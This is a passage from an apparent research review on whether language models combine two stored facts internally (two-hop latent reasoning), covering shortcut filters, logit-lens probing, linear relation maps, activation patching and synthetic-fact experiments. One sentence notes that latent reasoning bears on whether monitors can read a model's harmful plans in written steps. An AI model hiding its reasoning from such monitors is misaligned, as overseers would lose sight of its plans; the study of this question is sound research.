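Removing every head entity that shares a document with the answer also removes famous ones, because famous people appear in documents on many subjects. The remaining cases include the Filipino composer Ryan Cayabyab and Cambodia's Royal University of Law and Economics. A model's training data usually contains less about them than about Scarlett Johansson, so the model may have learned the first fact less firmly.

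Evidence on single facts supports this concern. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) reports that models answered questions about films and songs more accurately when the subject and answer appeared together more often in pretraining text, with partial correlations of up to 0.39. The pattern was less consistent for basketball players' birthplaces, where such pairs were too rare for weaker models to learn well.

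SOCRATES scores a model only on questions whose component facts it recalls correctly when asked for each separately, so missing facts can't explain its errors, but slow recall still can. A model may recall a birth year when asked for it directly but retrieve it too late to use it within a longer question. In four of the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the bridge entity first became readable at a later layer, on average, for prompts that the model got wrong than for prompts it got right. Finding the bridge entity later leaves fewer layers for retrieving the second fact. Copying activations from later layers back into earlier ones corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. This figure is an upper limit because it uses the best pair of layers for each prompt.

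The country questions are the best evidence that the filter doesn't make the results understate models' ability by much. Their head entities passed the same search for shared documents, yet the best models combined the facts over 80% of the time. An obscure head entity therefore doesn't prevent a model from combining facts, and obscurity alone is unlikely to explain scores of around 6% on the year questions.

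The unfiltered dataset's head entities are probably better known, but the filter could still account for part of the threefold difference between the datasets. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing filtered and unfiltered questions of the same type, matched for the model's confidence in each single fact. A drop that remained after matching would be much stronger evidence of shortcuts.

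### Telling the routes apart from internal signals

Filtering leaves few questions, so a method that could identify the route behind each individual answer would be useful. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Internal Reasoning Modes in LLMs*, propose one called the Attribute Rate Ratio (ARR). It applies the logit lens to the last token of the head entity and takes the 1,000 highest-scoring tokens. The attribute rate AR of an entity is the share of these tokens that also occur in Wikipedia passages about that entity, leaving out common words and word fragments. The ratio compares the bridge entity with the answer:

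ARR = log(AR(bridge) / AR(answer)).

A positive value means that the activation is more related to the bridge than to the answer. The method classifies cases with a positive value as latent reasoning and all others as shortcuts. In Llama 2 7B, the average rates were 58% for the bridge and 38% for the answer in cases labeled as reasoning, compared with 5% and 35% in cases labeled as shortcuts.

Across eight models from the Llama 2, Pythia and distilled DeepSeek-R1 families, the method agreed with the labels for 89% to 92% of the shortcuts and 86% to 89% of the reasoning cases. The significance of this agreement depends on the labels, which the team derived from the models' behavior. They labeled a question as a shortcut if the model still answered it correctly with the head entity or a relation masked, or if replacing words with synonyms changed a correct answer. They labeled it as latent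 reasoning only if neither test indicated a shortcut, the model knew both single facts, and the model named the bridge entity when asked to write out its steps.

None of these tests directly shows how a model reaches its answer. A model that infers "Peru" from "Machu Picchu" may answer without the first relation and still go through the bridge entity, so labeling its answer a shortcut would be wrong. A model that names Peru in its written steps may have used a direct association when it answered without writing steps. Yang, Sun and colleagues concede that written steps may not match the internal route and that their verification of the measure is not rigorous. They also tested the measure on the same two sets of questions they had compared before designing it.

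The sets also leave out unclear cases. For Llama 2 7B, the team started with 4,728 questions and labeled 1,878 as shortcuts and 328 as reasoning, leaving more than half unlabeled. Because shortcuts are so much more common, calling every labeled question a shortcut would be right 85% of the time, compared with 90% for the ARR. The next table converts the published accuracies into approximate counts.

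| Verdict of the ARR | Labeled shortcut | Labeled reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 1,696 | 40 |
| Latent reasoning | 182 | 288 |

Of the 470 answers that the method classifies as latent reasoning, about 39% are labeled as shortcuts. The signal is far better than chance, but a positive value for a single answer is weak evidence that the model combined two facts. A negative value can also have other explanations, since some models answer correctly with no readable bridge entity.

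An intervention supports the measure better than the accuracy figures do. Yang, Sun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on text that placed heads and answers side by side, which should encourage shortcuts. In the cases labeled as reasoning, the average rate for the bridge entity fell from 58% to 27%, while the rate for the answer barely changed, from 38% to 37%. The bridge entity's rate therefore went from above the answer's to below it, as expected if the model had begun to skip the bridge entity.

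## Composed facts represented as one direct step

When a head entity and an answer often appear together in training text, a model may learn to go from one to the other in a single step. Texts about Machu Picchu, for example, may mention Lima so often that a model never has to retrieve the bridge entity, Peru. In this direct mechanism, the model computes g(f(x)) from x with no detectable trace of f(x). SOCRATES excludes such pairs as possible shortcuts, but a direct link can also be a reliable way to store a fact. It becomes a problem when researchers look for two-hop reasoning inside a network, because they will find no bridge entity if their dataset consists of such facts.

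### Relations that a linear map approximates

The idea that a model can store a relation as one simple step comes from work on single facts. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, studied how a model gets from a subject, such as "Miles Davis", to an object, such as "trumpet". The computation runs through many nonlinear layers, but for some relations one matrix and one constant vector come close to it:

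o ≈ βWs + b,

where s is the subject's activation at a middle layer, o is the final activation that determines the next token, and β is a scaling factor. The team did not train W on labeled facts. They calculated how o changes when s changes slightly, for eight example subjects, and averaged the results. The map therefore comes from the model's own computation, which leaves less room for learning the dataset than a trained probe has.

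The maps were tested for faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is how often a map gives the same top token as the full model for a new subject. Causality is how often a map can be used in reverse to find a change to the subject's activation that makes the model give a chosen answer, such as "guitar" for Miles Davis.

In GPT-J, the linear maps were faithful for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. For the chief executives of companies, no linear method exceeded 6% faithfulness, although GPT-J named 69 of them correctly. A model can therefore store many facts of a relation that no such map captures.

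A map that works well may also capture something broader than its relation. In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) applied each relation's map to the subjects of other relations. Maps for the gender that a model associates with occupations, university degrees and character traits were nearly interchangeable, with a faithfulness of around 0.65 in any combination. They conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as gender or country, rather than particular relations. On new facts from 79 relations, their maps had an average accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.30 for always giving the relation's most common answer.

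### Frequency in the training text

Whether a relation has such a map seems to depend partly on the training text. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, counted how often the subjects and objects of 24 factual relations occur together in the text used to train three models. In the OLMo models, a relation's average count correlated with the causality of its map at 0.82, more strongly than the frequency of the subjects or the objects alone. Average causality was nearly perfect (above 0.9) once the count passed about 1,000 in OLMo 7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo 1B. How early in training the model reached that count made little difference.

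The thresholds are not strict, since some maps form at lower counts. A model can also be accurate without a good map. OLMo 7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but the map's causality was 44%, and stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) found a weaker link in the newer OLMo 3 7B. Across 28 relations, faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with co-occurrence and at 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. The two studies used different relations and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. Both are also observational, and controlling the frequencies would require training models from scratch.

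Neither study tested whether these results carry over to two-hop questions. If they do, a model whose training data often mentions a head entity together with the final answer might represent the composed relation as a single relation.

### Eighteen tasks with two steps

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested something close to this. Their comparison of opposites and films showed how much the choice of facts can matter. They released their paper, which covers 18 tasks, in October 2025 and revised it for the machine learning conference ICML 2026.

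| Type of task | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word, then its translation | 3 | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Creator of a book, song or film, then birth year | 3 | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Country of a landmark or park, then capital | 2 | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| A person's university, then its founder or founding year | 2 | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin |
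| Maker of a product, then its chief executive or headquarters | 2 | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Arithmetic | 4 | 699 → 709 → 1418 |
| Reversed spelling and rotated colors | 2 | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |

Each prompt contains ten solved examples of the task, followed by the test item. Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed on 20% to 100% of the items for which it could do every individual step. On a selection of four tasks, this failure rate, called the compositionality gap, fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 to 39% in the largest, so size helped, unlike in the GPT-3 results from 2022. However, the largest model did no better than the one with 70 billion parameters.

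To see how the model reached its correct answers, Khandelwal and Pavlick applied the logit lens to the activations at every layer and looked for the bridge entity. They scored its visibility by reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the bridge entity is the top token, 0.5 if it is second and 0.01 if it is hundredth. Each item's score was the highest value at any layer.

For opposites, the English opposite appeared before the Spanish word in nearly every item, while for films, the director appeared in almost none. Neither pattern was associated with correct answers. The visibility of the bridge entity explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy across tasks (r² = 0.22), and the entity appeared in many items that the model got wrong.

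Of all items, 82% had a reciprocal rank either below 0.1 or of at least 0.5, which Khandelwal and Pavlick describe as a distribution with two peaks. Some of this split comes from the scale, so it is weaker evidence of two separate mechanisms than it appears. An item falls between these ranges only if the bridge entity's best rank is between 3 and 10. Ranks of 11 and 50,000 both count as low, so the split could look sharp even if visibility varied smoothly from item to item.

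### The link with the embedding space

Khandelwal and Pavlick also make a more ambitious claim about why a model takes one route or the other. A token has an embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, and an unembedding, the vector that the output layer uses to score it. For each task, they averaged the embeddings of the input's tokens and fitted a map from this average to the unembedding of the answer's first token. They fitted the map on 100 examples and, on the rest, measured the cosine similarity between its outputs and the correct unembeddings.

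The first version of the paper used a linear regression, ŷ = Wx. The better it fitted a task, the less visible the bridge entity was, with an r² of 0.53. The revised version finds that the fit of a translation, which adds the same vector to every input (ŷ = x + b), predicts visibility better. For translations, r² was 0.65 for Llama 3 3B and averaged 0.66 over five models, so their fit accounts for about two thirds of the variation in visibility between tasks. The average for linear maps was 0.53.

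Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that pretraining turns some composed functions into "primitives", and that the model falls back on two steps for the rest. The correlation fits that idea, but a good fit can't by itself show that the model skips the bridge entity. Suppose both steps are linear:

f(x) ≈ W₁x + b₁ and g(z) ≈ W₂z + b₂.

Then the composed function is linear too:

g(f(x)) ≈ W₂W₁x + (W₂b₁ + b₂).

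For translations, the combined vector is b₁ + b₂, so a single map from x to the answer would fit well even if the model took both steps in turn.

### Whether clustered answers could produce the correlation

Another objection is that a guess ignoring the film might already score well on the fit measure, because birth years resemble one another much more than Spanish adjectives do. This objection is inferred from the design of the experiment, and nobody seems to have tested it.

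Llama 3's tokenizer makes this worse because it splits long numbers into groups of up to three digits, so the first token of 1942 is "194". The map for films therefore only has to predict the decade, and most directors were born in one of about ten decades.

Suppose every answer vector in a task consists of a part m that all the answers share and a part e of its own, at right angles to m. The constant guess m then has a cosine similarity to each answer of

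|m| / √(|m|² + |e|²).

The table shows this for three tasks, with invented lengths.

| Answers | Shared part | Own part | Cosine of the constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decades of birth | 2 | 1 | 0.89 |
| Capitals | 1 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Spanish adjectives | 1 | 2 | 0.45 |

The guess uses no information about the input, yet the tasks differ widely in how well it fits.

A translation is closely related to this guess. The best b is the average answer minus the average input, which gives

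ŷ = ȳ + (x − x̄).

The prediction is the average answer plus the difference between this input and the average input. Because x is an average over tokens, titles of several words probably differ less from one another than single words do. This would again favor films over opposites, regardless of what the model has stored about either.

A linear regression has a similar weakness. With 100 examples and embeddings of about 3,000 numbers, the standard solution makes every prediction a weighted sum of the 100 training answers. If those answers point in nearly the same direction, the predictions will tend to as well.

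The type of bridge entity could explain why the logit lens does not detect directors, which clustering alone would not explain. An opposite such as "authentic" is a common word, while the test for Martin Scorsese checks only for the first token of "Martin". Tasks about birth years could then have both a good fit and an undetected bridge for unrelated reasons, producing a correlation between the two.

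The appendices cover other models, a second decoding method and the single steps, but they contain no constant-guess baseline. In one result that fits the objection, a translation from the bridge entity to the answer predicted visibility nearly as well as one from the input to the answer (r² of 0.51 and 0.65), and both have the same set of answers. A translation from the input to the bridge entity, which has different answers, predicted almost nothing (r² of 0.02). The pattern is much weaker with linear maps, where the r² for the second step, from bridge entity to answer, was only 0.28.

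Other work on linear maps raises further concerns. Hernandez and colleagues reported a random-guess baseline for every relation and counted a prediction only if the top token matched the model's. Translations and maps that started from the input embeddings both did poorly on this stricter test. A vector can be very similar to the right decade and still be closer to a wrong one, so the results don't conflict. Merullo and colleagues prefer causality to faithfulness because faithfulness can be high when a model keeps predicting the same token. They also excluded the question of which continent a landmark is on because 74% of the answers were "Antarctica".

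Rohweder and colleagues found an extreme case with the birth years of US presidents. The map's faithfulness was 1.000, but only because every answer began with the same token, a space. When they moved the space into the prompt, faithfulness dropped to 0.74. Khandelwal and Pavlick also put the space in the prompt, so their study doesn't have this flaw. Rohweder and colleagues describe two other flaws that are harder to remove. If β is too small, the constant part of the map dominates and gives much the same object for every subject. If there are few possible answers, a map can be right by elimination. When prompted for where people had studied, OLMo 3 output "University" for 54 of 91.

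The frequency results don't establish a stored link either. A film's title and its director's birth year have little reason to appear together thousands of times, so it isn't obvious why this pair in particular would be connected in one step.

A researcher could easily check this objection by calculating how well the average training answer fits each task and subtracting that from the map's score, or by shuffling the answers within each task and fitting the maps again. If the correlation remained, it would be much better evidence that geometry determines which route the model takes.

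### The items, the excluded tasks and the wording of the prompts

One published example is a question about the headquarters of the company that makes the Toyota Alphard. The bridge (the company) and the answer (the city where it is headquartered) are both "Toyota", so a model can answer correctly by copying that word from the question. The item also can't show a separate trace of the bridge, because "Toyota" in the activations could represent the company, the city or the word in the question.

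Khandelwal and Pavlick dealt with this by removing every item in which two of the entities share a first token before analyzing the mechanism. This sensible rule also removes pairs such as "modern" and "moderno". The rule doesn't apply to the compositionality gap, where an item like the Toyota one can still count as a successful composition.

They also left out six tasks in which Llama 3 3B composed fewer than ten items correctly, including the one linking songs to their artists' birth years and both tasks about universities. The correlation therefore rests on 12 tasks, some of which are closely related. Three begin with the opposite of a word, two end in a birth year and two end in a capital. A few groups of similar tasks could produce much of the correlation, and repeating the analysis on more models doesn't rule this out, because the tasks stay the same. Leaving out the six tasks also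 limits the results to compositions that a small model could manage.

Most earlier studies, including TwoHopFact, used prompts that name both relations. Khandelwal and Pavlick instead gave the model ten input-output pairs, from which it had to infer how the inputs map to the outputs, because naming the steps could make the model more likely to take them. They named the relations only in an ablation.

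The choice is reasonable, but it may bias the results in the opposite direction. The ten pairs of films and years don't mention directors, and each year falls a few decades before the film came out, so a model could estimate the next year from the film's period. The models answered with only one token, so the right decade may have been enough to count as correct. An item solved this way would show no bridge entity, but the answer would be a guess rather than a composed fact stored as one step. Requiring an exact year would help separate the two, because it would be much harder to guess.

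### What an invisible bridge can mean

Failing to find the bridge entity with the logit lens is only weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it, because the lens can miss information that a relation's map recovers. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J nearly 12,000 prompts designed to make it repeat a falsehood, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo. The model's top answer was correct in only 2% of cases, but the correct object came first in 54% when they applied their map for the relation to the subject's activation. On ordinary prompts too, applying the output layer directly to the subject's activation, as the logit lens does, was far less faithful than using the relation's map.

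A map from films to directors might recover a director that the logit lens doesn't. The map would need its own control, because it can also recover a director that the model has stored but doesn't use for this question.

The measure can also miss a weak signal. TwoHopFact's first-hop test checked only whether the score of the singer's name changed, so a name ranked 5,000th could pass, even though Khandelwal and Pavlick would count that rank as no trace of the name. They repeated their analysis with a decoding method that passes an activation through the model's remaining layers and found broadly similar patterns, but the correlation with the fit of a linear map was lower (r² = 0.34).

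A visible bridge entity may also go unused, and Zhang and colleagues point to earlier findings that this happens often.

### What patching adds

Activation patching can test whether a model uses what an activation contains. A researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks how the answer changes. Khandelwal and Pavlick did this with pairs of tasks that share their first step. In one run, the model was asked to translate the opposite of a word into German. They took an activation from the place where that opposite was most visible and copied it into a run where the model was asked to translate the opposite of a different word into Spanish.

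The patch raised the score of the Spanish word for the first word's opposite by 0.20 on average. Neither run would give this answer by itself, so the activation must have carried the opposite, and the second run must have then translated it into Spanish. The score of the German answer rose by 0.24, so the activation also carried either that answer or the instruction to translate into German. The score of the original answer fell by 0.95, so the patch mostly disrupted the second run and only sometimes redirected it.

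This is direct but not very strong evidence that the model uses the bridge entity in the translation tasks. The effects were smaller for products and their makers, but larger in items where the company was visible than where it wasn't. In arithmetic, the patch mainly transferred the first run's own answer.

The patching experiment couldn't test the film task. It requires two tasks with the same first step, and no other task starts by finding a film's director. It also requires an activation in which the bridge entity is clearly visible, and the film task, which shows the least trace of a bridge entity of all the tasks, has almost no such activations.

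### Step-by-step composition in Gemma 2

*Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reached a different result for Google's Gemma 2 models with a similar type of prompt. In one version, the prompt lists pairs such as Sydney and Canberra, or Nantes and Paris, and ends with a city such as Oshawa. The correct answer is Ottawa, but the prompt mentions neither Canada nor capitals. Other versions start from universities or landmarks, or ask for the country's telephone code.

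The study patched attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention update. In one experiment, the prompt in the first run asked for the telephone code of a university's country, and the prompt in the second asked for the capital of a city's country. If the university is Swiss and the heads' output encodes its country, copying that output into the second run should push the model's answer toward Bern.

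In Gemma 2 27B, patching a single pair of heads moved the expected capital into the top ten in at least 73% of cases, and to first place in more than 40%. Without the patch, it typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

The heads probably carried "Switzerland" and not "Bern", although a country and its capital are closely linked. In the reverse experiment, the first run used a prompt about a capital and the second used one about a telephone code. Patching two pairs of heads put the expected code first in about 60% of cases, and a model is unlikely to compute a telephone code when the prompt is about a capital.

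The effect was strong with 20 examples in the prompt and weak with two, although even with two the heads distinguished between countries to some extent. Gemma 2 2B had only a weak and noisy version of the mechanism, and its accuracy was much lower.

A model can therefore still work in two steps when the relation is left out. The results may differ from those of the film task because Gemma 2 27B is about nine times the size of Llama 3 3B, or because there were 20 examples instead of ten. The type of fact may also matter, since the bridge in the main experiments is always a country. A smaller set of puzzles with companies as the bridge gave similar evidence, though accuracy was lower, and no puzzle used a person as the bridge.

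The methods also differ. Patching these heads can detect a country that the logit lens would miss, so the two studies could get different results even with the same model and questions. To compare them properly, a researcher could pair the film task with a second question about directors, such as their country of birth, and patch between the two questions in both models.

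## Two-hop tests on synthetic facts

Filters on natural questions can make shortcuts unlikely, but they can't rule them out because most companies keep their training text private. Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the facts. Suppose a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, only from documents the researchers wrote. The researchers know that no text linked Russ with Showing, so the model can't have memorized where Russ's spouse was born.

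Researchers who use synthetic facts must decide how the facts appear in training, and these decisions can create their own artifacts. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) gives an early example involving single facts. Its models memorized invented biographies almost perfectly, but even after being trained on questions about half of the people, they answered almost none about the other half. They did better when the training text described each person in several ways.

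### Invented couples and their birth cities

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *The Two-Hop Curse*, invented 693 chains like the one about Russ, each consisting of a person, a spouse and the spouse's birth city. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these chains. Each chain yields four types of question, and 243 of the chains appear in training only as single facts.

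| Type of question | Expected answer | 450 practice chains | 243 test chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is Russ's spouse? | Hay | training | training |
| Where was Hay born? | Showing | training | training |
| Where was Russ's spouse born? (with written steps) | Hay, then Showing | training | test |
| Where was Russ's spouse born? (answer only) | Showing | training | test |

The practice chains are meant to teach the models to combine facts. To avoid the problem with fixed wording, the team phrased every question and answer in 30 ways, which gave 68,580 training items.

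All four models learned the single facts and could combine them for the test chains when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

Accuracy could miss a slight tendency toward the right city, so Balesni and colleagues also measured the loss of the two open models, Llama and Qwen. They compared the loss on the correct answers with the loss on the same answers shuffled among the questions. If a model's predictions don't depend on who the question is about, the two losses will be equal on average, even if some answers are more common than others, so the comparison also controls for the answer prior. The two losses were nearly identical throughout training.

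Two attempts to help the models failed. In one, the team trained the layers in stages so that the first fact would sit in earlier layers than the second. This lowered the loss only slightly. In the other, they rewarded Llama for representing the bridge entity internally. It learned to do so for the chains it was trained on but not for new ones.

### Conditions in which composition works

However, Llama answered some of the test questions correctly without written steps when both facts about a chain appeared in the same training document. Accuracy dropped when facts about three other chains separated the two relevant facts. With ten other chains, it fell to chance, although the loss was still better than chance.

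This is weak evidence of two-hop reasoning. When Russ and Showing appear in the same document, a model can learn to associate them directly, as Balesni and colleagues point out. If a document contains four chains, a model that had only linked Russ with all four cities would beat chance by a wide margin. A better baseline would be the accuracy of picking a random city from the right document.

Llama also succeeded without fine-tuning when the prompt contained the two facts mixed with ten other chains. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested newer models (DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron) with their written reasoning switched off. They correctly answered at least 94% of questions with up to three hops when the prompt gave the facts under invented names, among 16 decoy chains. When they had to recall real facts from memory, they correctly answered only 37% to 64% of two-hop questions, even though they knew each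 individual fact. A test that supplies the facts in the prompt is therefore a poor measure of how well a model combines facts from memory.

The most informative condition mixes invented and natural facts. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B only the first fact in each pair, such as that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala. The model might already know the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from pretraining. They made 17 small datasets this way, each with about 20 invented facts, and asked 63 types of question.

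Llama recalled over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the natural ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written steps. If nearly all of these correct answers came from questions whose second fact it knew, it combined the facts in about 30% of the cases where it could have (20 out of 65). Its loss on the correct answers was also well below its loss on shuffled answers. Accuracy varied a lot between types of question, and few types were close to the average.

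Balesni and colleagues consider shortcuts impossible in this condition, which is nearly right. However, some of the datasets assign people a country of birth, and a surname like Virtanen could hint at Finland, though it gives no such hint about a favorite programming language.

### Why either kind of dataset can mislead

The mixed condition changed the paper's conclusion. The 2024 version called the failure on separate documents a "curse" and suggested it might be a fundamental limitation of language models. The November 2025 revision, retitled *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, concludes that models can combine separately learned facts under some conditions.

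It also warns that "negative results may miss latent capabilities while positive results may overstate them". Someone who tested only the fully invented chains would conclude that models can't combine facts internally. Someone who tested only natural questions might credit models with a general ability to do so when they had memorized the answers or had seen the facts together. Misjudging this ability could matter for safety, because a model that can't reason internally would have to write down any harmful plan, where a monitor could read it.

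### Which of the two facts needs practice

In the fully invented chains, neither of the two facts in a test question had appeared in any other two-hop question. Zhang and colleagues separated the two facts in their August 2026 study, using a method from *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025). They trained an eight-layer network from scratch on 40,000 single facts about 2,000 meaningless symbols. They built 273,600 two-hop training questions from 95% of these facts and used the other 5% in training only as single facts.

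Each test question then belongs to one of four splits, each labeled with two letters. The first letter describes the first fact, and the second letter describes the second. "I" means the fact came from the pool used for two-hop training questions, and "O" means it was set aside.

To see how this works, imagine a network that has learned four facts about Mara:

- Ivo's sister is Mara (practiced in two-hop questions).
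- Lena's boss is Mara (learned only singly).
- Mara was born in Brill (practiced in two-hop questions).
- Mara works for Tarn (learned only singly).

None of the four questions below appears in training. The last column gives the accuracy that Zhang and colleagues found for each split.

| Split | Question | First fact practiced | Second fact practiced | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| II | Where was Ivo's sister born? | yes | yes | 100% |
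| OI | Where was Lena's boss born? | no | yes | over 80% |
| IO | Who employs Ivo's sister? | yes | no | near 0% |
| OO | Who employs Lena's boss? | no | no | near 0% |

The network succeeded only if the second fact had been practiced. The test chains about couples and birth cities all belong to the OO split, so given this result, the models' failure on them is unsurprising.

### How the network handles the second fact

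The logit lens showed the bridge entity by layer 5, at the position of the first relation. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activation there with one for the same entity from a different single fact. In the example, they would take the activation for Mara from "Lena's boss" and insert it into a question about Ivo's sister.

Early in training, this usually made the network answer incorrectly. Later, the network could still answer correctly after replacements from practiced facts, and its accuracy on II questions rose at the same time. Replacements from unpracticed facts began to work later still, when the network also began to answer OI questions correctly. The network therefore seems to generalize once it represents Mara the same way regardless of which fact led to her.

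This doesn't help with an unpracticed second fact. When the network answers a single-fact question about Mara's employer, it has found Tarn by layer 5, and the remaining layers only turn that into an output. A linear map from layer 5 to the last layer fitted almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-hop questions. In a two-hop question, the upper layers have to start from Mara and look up her employer, which training on single facts never teaches them to do.

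A good linear fit can have several explanations, but two interventions support this one. Blocking attention to the relevant earlier symbol in layers 6 to 8 barely affected accuracy on single facts but reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Zhang and colleagues also trained these upper layers directly on the set-aside facts, feeding the facts in as layer-5 activations instead of symbols. Accuracy on IO and OO questions rose substantially, although training included no two-hop questions containing those facts.

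### Learning each fact twice

If the upper layers need to look up facts themselves, a network may have to store a second copy of each fact there. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (Johnston, Sanz and Belrose, 2025) looked for this second copy by measuring how much information networks of different sizes can hold. Earlier work had found a limit of about two bits per parameter for single facts.

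Suppose there are N people and R relations, and every relation leads to another person. Naming one person out of N takes log₂ N bits. The table gives the storage needed for three ways of answering all two-hop questions, with rounded figures for 1,000 people and 17 relations.

| Method | Bits needed | Example | Parameters at two bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy of each fact, used for both steps | N R log₂ N | 170,000 | 85,000 |
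| Two copies of each fact | 2 N R log₂ N | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Every two-hop answer memorized separately | N R² log₂ N | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

An ordinary transformer can't easily use the first method, because it computes the bridge entity only after the layers that hold the facts.

Johnston and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million parameters on invented profiles of up to 250,000 people. When the networks answered immediately, their capacity was more consistent with storing two copies of each fact than with the other two methods. When they wrote out the bridge entity first, their capacity was consistent with storing one copy, which makes sense because writing the name lets the network use the same layers again.

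The measurement is indirect, and the capacity figure it relies on is uncertain because these networks held about 1.6 bits per parameter instead of two on single facts alone. The pattern was also less regular in deeper networks. But a test of generalization supported the same conclusion. The networks answered new two-hop questions only if the first fact had appeared as a first step in training and the second fact as a second step.

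This partly contradicts the OI result, where the first fact needed no practice. The format of the data may explain the difference. In the symbolic data, a single fact and a two-hop question begin with the same two symbols, the head entity and the first relation. The network processes text from left to right, so its activations for those symbols are identical in both cases, and learning the single fact puts the bridge entity where it is needed to answer the two-hop question. The EleutherAI questions are in English, as in "What was Bob's mother?", and the network is trained to give the answer only after the question mark. This training doesn't require it to identify Bob's mother earlier, which it must do when the question continues with "'s boss". This explanation is an inference from the two formats, and an experiment that changed only the format could test it.

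### A dataset that traps small networks

The number of relations also determined whether a network learned to combine facts at all. Johnston and colleagues always trained on ten two-hop questions for every single-fact question. With R relations, there are R times as many different two-hop questions as single-fact ones, so each individual two-hop question appears

10 / R

times as often as each individual single-fact question. With 17 relations, this is about 0.6. With four relations, it is 2.5, which makes memorizing a two-hop answer more rewarding than learning a single fact.

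Small networks trained with four relations barely learned the single facts and failed on every kind of held-out question. Their capacity matched what would be expected if they had memorized each two-hop answer separately. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these networks use up their capacity on memorized answers before they can learn to combine facts. To switch methods, they would first have to get worse at the questions they have memorized. The same design with 17 relations shows that networks of this size can combine facts, but a researcher who had tried only four could have concluded that they can't.

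Linear probes did not reveal the difference between the two kinds of network, although it was obvious from the networks' answers to new questions. In the largest network that combined facts, probes reading the last layer at the relation's position had a loss of 3.81 for the bridge entity and 3.82 for an arbitrary other relation of the same person. Guessing would give 6.47. The bridge entity was thus hardly easier to find than people who had nothing to do with the question.

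### Using the same layers twice

If the problem is that the upper layers lack the facts, a network could reuse its lower layers for the second step. Zhang and colleagues built such a looped network by giving the top four layers the same parameters as the bottom four, so everything learned for the first pass is also available in the second. The table shows the network's accuracy in percent on symbols and on real facts from Wikidata.

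| Network and data | II | OI | IO | OO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, symbols | 100 | 97 | 97 | 84 |
| Llama-style, symbols | 100 | 99 | 83 | 54 |
| GPT-style, Wikidata | 100 | 98 | 79 | 66 |
| Llama-style, Wikidata | 99 | 98 | 74 | 62 |

The loop also made the bridge entity's representation more like that of an ordinary input. The cosine similarity between its activation at layer 5 and the same entity's activation at layer 1 was 0.81, compared with about zero in the standard network.

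The Wikidata results need some caution. No answer makes up more than 20% of the questions for any pair of relations, so guessing the most common answer can't explain the scores, but other regularities in real data might. For example, people often have the same citizenship as their spouses, so a network could answer a question about a spouse's citizenship from what it has learned about the person named. Testing an ordinary network on the same IO and OO questions would show how much such regularities contribute.

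The repair also depends on how many two-hop questions the training data contains. Zhang and colleagues used 7.2 two-hop questions for each single fact in the practiced pool. To reach this ratio with real facts, they had to select a dense part of Wikidata around 100 well-connected people. They cite a ratio of about 0.5 for one standard two-hop dataset.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, used about twice as many two-hop examples as single facts in their practiced group. Their plain looped network never answered more than 1.2% of OO-type questions correctly, and doubling the number of two-hop examples didn't help. *DiscoLoop* (2026) also reports that plain looped networks combine facts but remain far from perfect outside the training distribution.

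Zhang and Chen then designed a looped network that passes the bridge entity to the second pass as an ordinary input token. One version's accuracy on these questions peaked at an average of 99% when they trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers do with language models, its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. The network could still recall the single facts at the end, so the decline came from the second step. Many controlled studies, including the EleutherAI one, train only on answers, and their results may not carry over to models trained to predict every token.

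### Whether fine-tuned facts are a fair test

One objection to the experiment on couples and birth cities is that fine-tuning may store facts differently from pretraining. Scala appears in many contexts in the pretraining data, but the model has learned only two facts about Hay. If facts learned in isolation are hard to use, a model's failure to combine them is weak evidence about how it uses knowledge from pretraining.

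*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) distinguishes active facts, which a model can use in further inferences, from inert facts, which it can only recall. Perfect scores on the single facts therefore can't fully answer the objection.

The mixed condition is better evidence that fine-tuned facts are not unusable in general. Llama had learned about Nadia Hassan-Virtanen only through fine-tuning, and it could still combine what it had learned with a natural fact. However, this shows only that a fine-tuned fact can serve as the first step, because the second fact was always natural. Balesni and colleagues did not test a natural first fact with a fine-tuned second one, and they have no explanation for why one natural fact makes such a difference.

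The four splits suggest an explanation. Pretraining text probably contains sentences that use facts about Scala as the second step of a combination, but no text does this for Hay's birthplace. The mixed questions would then belong to the OI split and the fully invented ones to OO. On this account, the results depend on whether the model has practiced using the second fact this way, not on whether it learned the fact in pretraining or fine-tuning.

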